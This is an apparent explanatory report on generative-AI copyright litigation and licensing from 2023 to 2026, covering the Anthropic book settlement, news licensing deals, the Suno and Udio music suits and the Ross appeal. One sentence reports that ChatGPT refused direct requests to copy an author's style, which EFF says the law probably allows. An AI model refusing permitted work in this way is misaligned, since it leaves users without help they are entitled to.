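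German law has no general fair use defence, so OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to extract information. The judges accepted that the exception can cover copies a developer makes to prepare such an analysis. They held that it does not cover lyrics the finished model retains, because keeping a whole text is more than extracting information from it.

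The London and Munich courts reached opposite results on whether a model's weights hold copies, largely because the evidence differed. Smith found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's photographs, while the Munich judges had evidence of lyrics that the model had output. The question is less decisive under American law, since Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised books and still found fair use.

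The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics of nine songs in its models and output, to disclose information about their use, and to pay damages. It did not order ChatGPT offline, and the service continued in Germany. Of these rulings, this one comes closest to interfering with a model itself. Filtering the output would leave the lyrics in the weights, so strict compliance could require OpenAI to alter or retrain the model it offers in Germany. The judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it.

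## The Anthropic authors' case and its $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic came closer than any other leading developer to the ruin that forecasters had described. Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that it could train Claude on books, but left the claims over its library of pirated copies for a trial due to begin on 1 December. The three writers had sued over six books, so even at the maximum of $150,000 per book for wilful infringement, Anthropic would have owed them no more than $900,000.

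On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a class, expanding the dispute from six books to hundreds of thousands. Anthropic had objected that working out which books it had downloaded and who owned them would be a nightmare. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup answered this objection mostly from the company's own files.

When an Anthropic co-founder copied five million books from LibGen, he also downloaded a catalogue listing each book's title, author, publisher and ISBN. The catalogue included a *hash* for each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so an expert can check whether a file on Anthropic's servers matches its catalogue entry. In 2022 Anthropic's engineers used a similar catalogue to avoid downloading books from the Pirate Library Mirror that they already had from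 LibGen.

The authors' expert, Ben Zhao, proposed another check for doubtful cases. A program would split a known book into sentences, drop those shorter than ten words, compute a hash for each of the rest and search for the same hashes in Anthropic's files. Zhao found the authors' own books this way.

Alsup refused to certify two other classes. One covered Books3, which had no catalogue and included files with names like "math", so he saw no practical way to identify the copyright owners. The other covered books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, and he had already ruled that the scanning was fair use.

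Anthropic warned Judge Alsup of "ruinous statutory damages", which it calculated as $750 billion, or $150,000 for each of five million books. Alsup replied that it could not be true that "as the scope of copying grows, so does the impunity", and that the Ninth Circuit does not let judges refuse to certify a class because the defendant might owe an enormous sum.

### Where the trillion-dollar figure came from

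Other estimates used a larger number of books. Anthropic had taken up to seven million copies from pirate libraries, and seven million awards of $150,000 would total $1.05 trillion. The Capitol Forum's *Anthropic Facing Massive Potential Damages in Newly Certified Copyright Class Action* reported that an award could in theory exceed $1 trillion. Constitutional limits on excessive damages would almost certainly reduce it, the article said, but even a fraction of the maximum could ruin the company.

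The trillion-dollar figure was calculated as if every file were a work that qualified for an award, but most did not qualify. Some files were duplicates, which do not earn a second award. The class covered only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and were registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. Registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The registration requirement probably excluded the most books, since many self-published and foreign authors never register in the United States. Eight Italian publishers later unsuccessfully asked the court to widen the list.

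The final list had 482,460 works, about 7 per cent of the seven million.

| Award per work | 482,460 works | 7 million works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million | $5.25 billion |
| $3,000 (approximate settlement rate) | $1.45 billion | $21 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion | $210 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $72.4 billion | $1.05 trillion |

The shorter list also ruled out part of a more careful estimate. In July 2025, before anyone knew how many works would qualify, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic seeks stay of class action suit by Bartz book authors* (2025) described thousands of jury awards simulated with ChatGPT and Claude. Both chatbots gave a 95 per cent probability of an award of $1 billion or more. They put the chance of $100 billion or more at about 10 and 14 per cent, but no jury could lawfully have awarded that much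 for 482,460 works. An award of $1 billion was still plausible, since it required an average of only about $2,070 a book.

### "Inordinate pressure" to settle

On 24 July Anthropic (2025) asked Alsup to pause the case while it tried to appeal. It argued that class certification had created a likely "death-knell situation", in which a defendant has to give up even if its defence is good. It said a trial in four months exposed it to "potentially business-threatening" damages, and that it might have to negotiate "regardless of the strength of its case". It also called itself the smallest of the language-model developers facing such suits.

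A week later Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) quoted the company's complaint of "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits". Anthropic also accused Alsup of rushing to approve a class of nearly seven million potential claimants, according to Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025).

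Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing its position as desperate, but a writers' group also said that certification put significant financial pressure on the company to settle. The group, Authors Alliance (2025), supported the petition together with EFF and library associations.

Alsup refused the pause on 11 August. In the *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he called Anthropic's argument a "doomsday calculation" that "piles assumption upon assumption", because it assumed that the company would lose badly at every stage and then need an appeal bond large enough to ruin it. A defendant that loses at trial usually needs such a bond, which guarantees payment, to stop the winner from collecting the money during an appeal, so a large enough verdict could ruin a company before a higher court reviewed the case. Alsup pointed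 out that Anthropic could still present evidence at trial that it had downloaded the books only for training, that the jury might accept this, and that he would then decide whether it was fair use. He wrote that if Anthropic lost big, it would be because "what it did wrong was also big".

The authors' lawyers also answered the death-knell argument by telling the Ninth Circuit that an agreement capped the appeal bond at $5 billion, according to Mealey's *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici’s Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (2025). The cap would have made it easier for Anthropic to appeal a very large verdict, but it would not have reduced the verdict, and $5 billion was still a great deal for the company to guarantee.

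On 13 August Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit for an emergency pause, before notices could go out to as many as seven million people. Its petition challenging the class was still pending when the two sides signed a preliminary agreement later that month.

Some lawyers had expected a settlement. In July 2025, experts told Publishers Weekly that Anthropic could face a billion-dollar settlement if the authors won (*Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed*). Avery Williams, a lawyer at McKool Smith, told The Recorder that the potential damages might quickly reach a point where Anthropic "would be motivated to settle".

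### What Anthropic agreed to

The parties filed the settlement on 5 September 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest in four instalments ending in September 2027, and it cannot recover any money that authors and publishers leave unclaimed. The sum is about $3,100 per listed work before costs. IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025) reported that the authors' lawyers rounded this to $3,000 and presented it as four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages.

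Alsup at first withheld approval, then gave it provisionally on 25 September. After he stopped hearing cases, the suit passed to Judge Martínez-Olguín, who had earlier dismissed some of the authors' claims against OpenAI. She approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The terms below come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

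The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. This clause does not mention Books3.

In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed works. They kept any claims over Claude's outputs and over conduct on or after 25 August 2025. Owners of unlisted books gave up nothing. Alsup had contrasted this with the proposed Google Books settlement, which a court rejected in 2011 because it would have released future claims. The Google settlement also offered at most about a tenth as much per book.

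The settlement did not require Anthropic to withdraw, retrain or alter any model. The company stated that neither library, nor any part of one, was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If so, it could destroy the files without affecting any Claude model on sale. That statement does not cover Books3 or models that the company never released. Alsup had found that Anthropic copied some pirated books for training, and in August 2025 he complained that it still had not said which ones.

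Anthropic had won on the question of training, and its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said that the ruling "remains the law today", according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). But the Ninth Circuit never reviewed that ruling because the case settled.

### Objections that the sum was too small

Judge Martínez-Olguín received 54 objections or comments. About twenty argued that $1.5 billion was too little, many of them pointing to the maximum of $150,000 per work. At $3,000 a book, owners would get 2 per cent of that. One objector, Ruden, asked her to make the parties go to trial.

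She replied that these objectors had not made "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards of a trial". A jury or judge might have found for Anthropic, leaving the owners with nothing. The Ninth Circuit might have reversed the class certification. Even a verdict of many billions would have led to years of appeals. Anthropic could have argued that the total was unconstitutionally large, and its finances might have changed in the meantime.

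Her reply is persuasive on the amount. A judge reviewing a settlement asks whether it is fair, not whether the lawyers could have got more, and the owners' certain $3,000 compares well with the $750 that she, following Alsup, called the most common award. The objectors had a stronger argument that the list excluded many authors whose books Anthropic had also taken. Martínez-Olguín answered that those authors could still sue. Few will find it worthwhile, because an author who registered too late cannot claim statutory damages.

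Other objectors asked for licensing schemes, for Claude to name its sources, for an end to training on scanned books and, in one case, for the deletion of Anthropic's models. Martínez-Olguín refused because the settlement could not provide any of these things.

By 16 April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent of the list. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that participation in class settlements averages below 10 per cent by some estimates. The court cut the lawyers' fees to $101.6 million from the $300 million they first requested. Courtney Milan, a writer quoted by Writer Beware, calculated that about $3,127 would remain for each claimed work. Authors generally must split this equally with their publishers if the publishing contract is still in force. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, could receive about $21 million.

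Only 350 copyright owners validly opted out of the class by the deadline, removing 1,802 works from the settlement. If courts awarded the maximum damages for wilful infringement on all of those works, they could cost Anthropic about $270 million, less than a fifth of the settlement. About a hundred of the authors and publishers who opted out have joined a group of lawsuits. They include the novelist Laura Esquivel, whom the judge allowed to opt out late, partly because she had suffered a stroke.

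Three appeals followed, two of them from law firms that wanted a share of the fees. The third, filed on 31 August 2026 by a class member, challenged the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. The settlement takes effect only once any appeals are over, so this one could delay payment. It could also reopen the deal, although the judge's detailed answers to the objections make that unlikely.

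### Anthropic's ability to pay

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement for AI Downloads* (2025) notes that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had recently reached about $5 billion when the parties filed the settlement. Three days earlier, the company had announced a $13 billion investment at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement therefore equaled less than four months' revenue at that rate, about 12 per cent of the new investment and less than 1 per cent of the valuation.

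The settlement is best compared with Anthropic's new funding. A company cannot spend its valuation, which is an estimate of what its shares are worth, and a fast-growing company has usually committed most of its revenue to running costs. Anthropic could afford $1.5 billion because investors were willing to finance it, and paying in instalments over two years made it easier.

The other amounts in the table would have affected Anthropic very differently. The minimum, $362 million, was less than a month's revenue. The ordinary maximum of $14.5 billion would have exceeded all the new funding. The wilful maximum was over 14 years' revenue at the 2025 rate, and about 40 per cent of the valuation. Investors announced their $13 billion a week after the parties told the court they had a deal, and might have offered less, or nothing, if Anthropic had still been about to face a jury.

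### How close Anthropic came to ruin

One reading of the case is that AI companies can absorb copyright claims. Anthropic paid the largest known copyright settlement in US history, kept every model on the market and continued to raise money. The payment also ended most of its legal exposure over the two libraries. This is good evidence about large, well-funded developers but little evidence about smaller ones, since a start-up with $50 million could not have paid even the minimum statutory damages for the same books.

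The case also supports the more alarming view that a trial could have ended the company. An average award of about $27,000 a book, within the ordinary range and far below the maximum, would have used up the entire $13 billion. The authors' lawyers also had damaging evidence of wilfulness. When the Pirate Library Mirror became available, Anthropic's co-founder wrote "just in time!" to colleagues, and one of them replied "zlibrary my beloved", referring to the pirate site the collection came from.

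For a ruinous verdict, Anthropic would still have had to lose its remaining fair use defence, the jury would have had to choose an award far above the usual $750, and the judge and the appeals courts would have had to leave most of that award in place. If Alsup allowed it, Anthropic could also have told the jury that it had later bought print copies of many of the same books. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a verdict, but it was high enough for the company to pay $1.5 billion to avoid it.

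Bankruptcy would not necessarily have taken Claude offline either. The models were Anthropic's main asset, so the authors and other creditors would have had a strong reason to keep them running or sell them to another company.

The forecasters who predicted bankruptcy were partly right. Daniel Gervais's 2023 warning of potentially fatal damages describes Anthropic's position in August 2025 quite well. But the forecasts of 2022 to 2024 were mostly about training on copyrighted works, and Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on that. The company was in danger because it had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and kept them.

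## Licensing deals, music settlements and changes to products, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic paid authors for books it had already taken. Other developers paid copyright owners in advance, though the big news publishers split over whether to accept such deals. The New York Times sued OpenAI, while News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a five-year contract with the company in May 2024, reportedly for $250 million.

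Rob Kelly, host of *Media & the Machine* and former head of a magazine company's licensing business, had logged 99 AI licensing deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Kelly thinks the Times sued quickly because it already knew what its journalism was worth from licensing it to Google for $100 million.

### News deals and their prices

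Developers seldom publish what they pay, so most of the sums below come from press reports.

| Date | Publisher and buyer | Reported sum | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Dec 2023 | The New York Times, Google | $100 million | Licence for Times content |
| 2023 to 2024 | Axel Springer and Dotdash Meredith, OpenAI | $10–16 million a year | Content licences |
| May 2024 | News Corp, OpenAI | $250 million over five years | Current and archived articles, shown in answers |
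| Feb 2025 | The Guardian, OpenAI | None published | Summaries in ChatGPT that credit the newspaper |
| By June 2026 | News Corp, Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Use in Meta's AI products |
| 2026 | Reach, Amazon | Varies with use | Use by the Nova model and the Alexa assistant |

The Associated Press, the Financial Times, Time, Vox Media and Le Monde have also signed deals with AI companies. Reddit has licensed its users' posts to OpenAI and Google. The Times has licensed its journalism to Amazon while continuing to sue OpenAI, so it objects to OpenAI's terms rather than to AI companies using its work.

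News Corp's contract is worth about $50 million a year, at least ten times what OpenAI had reportedly offered some other publishers. One reason for the difference is that News Corp supplies more than a dozen titles in three countries. Kelly points out that $50 million looks small compared with a media company's revenue but is almost all profit, since the articles already exist.

### What the developers are buying

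A developer needs to copy a newspaper's archive only once to train a model on it, but the model has no information about later events. To answer a question about last night's election, a chatbot has to find and copy relevant new articles and write its answer from them. Because the publisher can try to block that access, it can charge for it even if courts decide that training is fair use.

Under the deal described in OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), News Corp sold OpenAI access to current and archived articles from The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London, the New York Post and others, and permission to display them in response to users' questions. Kelly found that training featured in the vast majority of deals announced in 2024, but was the emphasis in only 40 to 50 per cent of deals by September 2026. A larger share of the money now goes to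 live answers.

Contracts increasingly tie payment to use, as Reach's contract with Amazon does. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence under which payments depend on how much of a publisher's content a product uses and whether the product credits the publisher, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026). A publisher might earn less when an AI product uses its article only to check a fact.

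Some publishers want customers more than licensing fees. Yelp's contract with OpenAI adds a button to ChatGPT's answers that lets users ask a plumber for a quote. Kelly expects the Times to settle with OpenAI before OpenAI goes public, on similar terms that would let the Times sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT.

Developers also sign licensing deals to prevent or end lawsuits. EFF wrote that they were making as many deals as they could to stave off suits. In the clearest case, the Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI and then dropped the suit in return for a commercial agreement (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). But fear of being sued doesn't explain every contract. OpenAI signed the Associated Press before the Times sued, and in December 2026 it renewed its agreement with the magazine publisher Future (2026), which suggests that it valued the content.

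Google is more careful with its wording. Tobitt noted that Google presented its first AI deals with publishers, in December 2025, as extensions of existing partnerships and did not mention licensing. A company that argues that training needs no permission has good reason to avoid the word, because opponents can cite its licences in court.

Publishers have begun to organise, and in October 2026 the Times joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licences (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are the worst placed, because large ones can afford lawyers and small ones mainly want readers to find them. Collective schemes might help medium-sized publishers, though Kelly said that, as far as he knew, the publishers in one such scheme, ProRata, had not yet received any money.

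### The record labels sue Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio turn a written prompt into a finished song with vocals. In June 2024 the Recording Industry Association of America organised suits against both on behalf of the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner. The labels asked for damages and an injunction. Universal tried to show that some of Udio's songs closely resembled recordings it owned, including Frank Sinatra's "My Way" and ABBA's "Dancing Queen".

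These suits were a better test of the shutdown forecasts than the case against ChatGPT. A music generator does only one thing, its developer trains it almost entirely on recordings, and its songs compete with those recordings on the same streaming services. Suno also admitted most of the copying. Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) quotes court filings in which Suno said its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Both companies argued that the copying was fair use.

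Neither court had ruled on that defence when the settlements began. Universal Music Group (2025) announced an agreement with Udio on 30 October 2025 that included compensation for past copying and licences for a new service trained only on authorised music. In the meantime, Udio had to keep users' songs in a "walled garden", where people could listen to them but not take them elsewhere. It also had to add filters and audio fingerprinting, which identifies a recording from its sound.

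Udio stopped all downloads the day it announced the settlement. Customers had been paying for that feature, and they complained of betrayal and began to leave. A few days later Udio gave them 48 hours to save their songs, according to FBC News' *AI song generator Udio offers brief window for downloads* (2025). The same report mentioned that the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, had just asked President Trump to have federal lawyers intervene in AI copyright cases because of "potentially company-killing penalties". Udio avoided such a penalty by settling and giving up downloads.

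Warner settled with Udio in November 2025 and with Suno a week later. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that both sums were undisclosed. The published terms of the Suno deal restricted the product more than any American court had. Warner Music Group (2025) said that Suno would replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026 and limit downloads.

### What Suno had to change

Suno introduced the download limits on 3 September 2026. Free users get seven downloads in total, while subscribers get 20 or 60 a month, depending on their plan, and can buy more (Suno, *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service*, 2026). The most expensive plan has no limit for people who use Suno's professional editing software. The company said the limits would make it harder for "bad actors" to export music in bulk.

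Six days later, Suno launched its v6 models and retired all the old ones. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Music Business Worldwide that the company had trained v6 from scratch (*Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026). It used data from Warner and other partners, and records of which of two generated songs a user had preferred. It used nothing from Universal or Sony. The partners receive a share of Suno's revenue, but the company has not published the rate.

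Warner obtained by contract the retirement of Suno's models, which was close to the destruction order that no American judge had granted. Suno's service continued without interruption because the replacement was ready, so the retirement counts as a constraint rather than a halt.

Suno calls v6 its best model yet. If it is, that weakens Andreessen Horowitz's argument that developers need nearly everything as training data. Brody said that much of a model's improvement comes from how engineers design it and tune it to users' preferences, rather than from its data. However, those preferences were about songs generated by the earlier, unlicensed models. According to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026), Universal and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. No court has decided whether an earlier model's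 infringement can carry over to a new model in this way.

### Who was still suing in late 2026

Sony had settled with neither company, and Universal was still suing Suno.

| Rights holder | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled October 2025 | Suing |
| Warner | Settled November 2025 | Settled November 2025 |
| Sony | Suing | Suing |
| Merlin, for independent labels | Licensed January 2026 | No deal announced |
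| Kobalt, a music publisher | Licensed April 2026 | No deal announced |
| BMG | No deal announced | Licensed 2026 |
| Believe, a distributor | Licensed | Licensed September 2026 |

In April 2026 Believe was refusing to distribute songs made with Suno's models, but in September it became a Suno partner, as Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* (2026) reported.

The remaining plaintiffs have greatly increased the sums at stake. Their original complaint against Suno listed 560 recordings, which came to $84 million at the maximum damages of $150,000 each. After gaining access to Suno's training data, they used fingerprinting software to find their recordings in it and asked to add 61,026 more. Judge Dennis Saylor refused on 18 August 2026 because the change would delay a decision on fair use, but said the labels could sue separately. They did so a month later over 60,202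 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Sony had already filed a second suit against Udio in July, over 30,117 recordings, after another judge turned down a similar request.

The exposure formula gives a wide range for Suno's second suit.

| Award per recording | Total for 60,202 recordings |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $45 million |
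| $3,000 (approximate rate in the Anthropic settlement) | $181 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $1.8 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $9.0 billion |

Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* (2026). An average award of about $6,600 a recording would use up $400 million, and the maximum award would exceed the company's valuation. Suno could probably survive an award at the rate Anthropic paid, but not one near the ordinary maximum.

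The damages estimates in Udio's case are just as far apart. Sony's claim could reach $4.5 billion, but Udio says any infringement was innocent and damages could be as low as $200 a recording, or $6 million in total. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was ‘quintessential fair use’* also reports that Udio admits taking some of its training data from YouTube with the downloading program YT-DLP.

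That admission matters because US law separately forbids breaking the technical measures that control access to a work, with damages of up to $2,500 for each act. The labels say that YouTube hides the address of each audio file behind a "rolling cipher" and that the program gets around it. Suno, which used the same tool, replied that YouTube's videos are freely accessible, so the cipher can only be a control on copying, which the provision does not cover. Saylor let the claim proceed in August 2026 but said he would need evidence of how the tools work before deciding it. Like the claim that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, it concerns how a developer got the works, not what it did with them.

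A fair use ruling in the Suno case is unlikely before the second half of 2027. Both sides have proposed 22 June 2027 as the date for summary judgment motions, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which counted nine music suits against Suno in American courts. Suno's licences with some rights owners have not protected it from suits by others. One plaintiff, the publisher Round Hill Music, says its damages could approach or exceed $1 billion and that it does not intend to settle. Groups that own rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music sued Suno in November 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*).

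Suno also largely lost to GEMA in Germany on 31 July 2026, in the same Munich court that had ruled against OpenAI. Suno had argued that American fair use law justified its training and that the German judges had no jurisdiction to assess this, according to the law firm CMS (2026). Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) cited early reports that the judges had assessed it anyway and found that the training was not fair use. Suno can appeal, and an American court need not follow a German court's reading of American law.

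Suno has still attracted investors. An early funding round valued it at about $500 million, according to the labels' complaint. Its valuation reached $2.45 billion in November 2025, the month it settled with Warner, and more than doubled over the next seven months.

### Do developers pay half to two thirds of their revenue?

Calacanis had suggested that the sellers of language models might pay copyright owners half to two thirds of their revenue. OpenAI pays News Corp $50 million a year, which would be 1 per cent of the $5 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic had reached by September 2025. OpenAI was earning more than that, so its percentage is lower. A developer with $5 billion in revenue would need 50 contracts of News Corp's size to reach half, and about 67 to reach two thirds. The 99 deals on Kelly's list are spread across the whole industry, and some are worth far less than News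 Corp's.

The result is the same for the whole market. EFF estimated the market for licensed training data at $2.5 billion, and half of Anthropic's revenue at the September 2025 rate would have covered that entire amount.

Anthropic's settlement with authors comes closer to the forecast than any publisher's contract does. It costs the company an average of $750 million a year over two years, or 15 per cent of its 2025 revenue rate. But the payments do not rise with Anthropic's sales, and they will end in 2027.

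All-In Predictions marked Calacanis's forecast "inconclusive" in November 2025 and noted that OpenAI's largest revenue-sharing obligation, about 20 per cent, was to Microsoft. Calacanis was partly right about the form of payment, since Suno now shares revenue with labels and Yahoo pays into a collective licence. He has so far been wrong about the amount, because no language-model developer is known to share anything near half of its revenue. A music generator might come closer, because its product depends on a few large catalogues whose owners can refuse to license them, but neither Suno nor Udio has disclosed its rate.

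### What changed without a ruling

Developers including Anthropic and Stability AI began filtering output before any court required it. In April 2025, six months before its first settlement, Udio announced a partnership to watermark its songs and stop users from uploading recordings they did not own. By July 2026 ChatGPT was refusing direct requests to copy an author's style, according to a report cited by Copyhype. EFF points out that copyright does not protect style, so the law probably allows what OpenAI was blocking.

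Lawsuits also gave developers a reason to disclose less about their training data. A copyright owner who cannot find out what a developer copied cannot list the works in a complaint, which limits the possible damages. Universal and Sony say they named only 560 recordings at first because Suno would not disclose what it had trained on. By the time the labels had the information, Judge Saylor thought it was too late to add the rest to that case. Suno also asked him to seal the total number of audio files it had used. Udio let the labels' representatives examine its training data only in secured rooms at its lawyers' office.

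Secrecy about training data delayed the larger claims by about two years but did not prevent them. Journalists also found ways around the secrecy, such as a tool built by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic that lets musicians search known training datasets for their songs. Planet Money reported that artists such as SZA have found their work there.

Some data became harder to obtain. The site that hosted the pirated Books3 collection removed it in August 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Many publishers have also told AI companies not to use crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, on their sites. Both changes hurt newcomers more than established developers, which already have copies of what they collected earlier.

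In the autumn of 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to cover certain legal costs if copyright owners sued business customers over the output of their products. This removed one reason for companies to avoid generative AI and moved the risk to the firms best able to bear it. Start-ups can make the same promise, but customers have less reason to rely on it.

### Who gains from licensing

Copyright owners use existing licences as evidence in new lawsuits. In its second suit against Udio, Sony argues that Udio's contracts with Universal and Warner prove "that a functioning market exists" for licensing recordings to AI companies, and that Udio knows it needs permission, according to Complete Music Update's *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026). A developer can answer that it paid to avoid the cost of a trial, and EFF thinks training is almost certainly fair use despite the licences.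 Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licensing fees for training as harm, though the appeals ruling against Ross has reopened the question.

Musicians dispute how the labels divide the money. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner, claiming that they had licensed its members' recordings to AI companies without paying the musicians or saying which recordings were covered. The union relies on a contract clause that requires the labels to pay for any "new use" of a recording, according to Complete Music Update's *US musicians’ union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026). The labels have asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the contract does not cover AI. The songwriter Tiffany Red, who wrote a song for the singer Zendaya while signed to Universal, asked Planet Money where her share was.

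EFF objects to licensing for a different reason, arguing that if developers must pay for training data, only wealthy companies will be able to build generative AI. Andreessen Horowitz, which is an investor in Udio, made the same prediction in 2023.

The music cases support the argument up to a point. Udio, which calls itself a small company, lost its download feature and many of its paying users. Suno could afford to license catalogues and train new models from scratch because it had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. But Warner licensed its music to both start-ups, so small developers can get licences if they accept the owner's conditions. No one can count how many founders decided not to start a music company after seeing those conditions.

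## The appeals ruling against Ross and the OpenAI case in 2026

Ross Intelligence is the clearest example of an AI company that closed because of a copyright suit. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), Thomson Reuters sued the legal-search start-up in May 2020, and Ross shut down its service in 2021, citing the cost of the case. Ross kept litigating after it closed. Judge Bibas rejected its fair use defence in February 2025, and on 29 September 2026 it lost in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The Third Circuit was the first US appeals court to rule on whether training AI is fair use.

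### How Ross used Westlaw's headnotes

A lawyer who wants to know whether a landlord can evict a tenant for paying late has to find earlier court decisions on the point. Westlaw helps with *headnotes*, short summaries of the points of law in each decision. Clicking a headnote takes the reader to the passage it summarises. Nobody owns the decisions, but Thomson Reuters has a registered copyright in Westlaw and its headnotes.

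Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. Their product was a search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from about ten million court decisions, according to Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves's opinion for the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). To train it, Ross needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. Ross asked for a licence to use Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross then paid another company, LegalEase Solutions, to write the examples.

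LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, which the drafter labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. For example, a headnote might state that a landlord who accepts late rent gives up the right to evict the tenant for that delay. A drafter could rephrase this as a question and then look for passages that answer it. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The memos therefore drew on both the Westlaw editors' wording and their matching of points of law to passages.

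Ross's customers saw only passages from the decisions, never the headnotes. But Ross advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch.

### Closed by legal costs

Ross's closure does not closely match the forecasts of 2022 to 2024, which mostly warned about what a developer would owe if it lost. Ross closed because of the cost of defending itself, and its product went offline before any court had issued an injunction or awarded damages against it. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called the company bankrupt, while other writers call it defunct or say only that it shut down.

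No court has set damages since, because the 2026 appeal covered only two legal questions that Bibas sent to the higher court before the case was finished. Bibas found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. If each headnote counts as a separate work, statutory damages would be between $1.7 million and $336 million. If Westlaw counts as one compilation, they would be at most $150,000, and a start-up could spend far more on lawyers than it would owe in damages.

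The explanation for Ross's closing comes from the company itself, and other problems may have contributed. It is still plausible, because six years of litigation against a much larger competitor is a heavy expense for a start-up, and potential customers may hesitate to rely on a service that a court might shut down.

### The judge who changed his mind

In September 2023 Bibas largely refused to decide the case without a jury. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, he postponed the trial two days before it was due to begin, invited new arguments, and reversed himself on nearly every issue in February 2025. Bibas (2025) explained the reversal in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, writing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong".

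Bibas had to decide which headnotes Ross had copied. An expert for Ross had said that the memo questions based on 2,830 headnotes closely resembled those headnotes but differed significantly from the court decisions. He compared the texts himself and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that Ross had copied 2,243 of the headnotes.

On fair use, the nature of the work favoured Ross because Bibas found the headnotes "not that creative". The amount taken also favoured Ross because users received none of the headnotes. But Ross's purpose was commercial and much like Westlaw's. The law firm Finnegan noted that Bibas compared Ross's tool, which returned existing decisions in response to a question, to Westlaw's use of headnotes to return a list of cases. Bibas also found that Ross had harmed the markets for Westlaw and for headnotes as AI training data.

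### Purpose and market harm on appeal

The three appeals judges upheld the ruling unanimously. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", though Ross had presented it as being about the future of legal technology. She held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright, that Ross had used them for "a highly similar purpose", and that it had set out to compete directly with their owner.

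The finding on purpose matters most for other developers. Ross had argued that it used the headnotes only internally, to teach software which passages answer which questions, and that this differs from showing them to readers. Brinsa reads the ruling as focusing on the purpose of the finished model, which was to help lawyers find relevant passages, rather than on the training step. Thomson Reuters, which owns the headnotes, had also trained its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus, on them, so it was already using them in the way Ross described as new.

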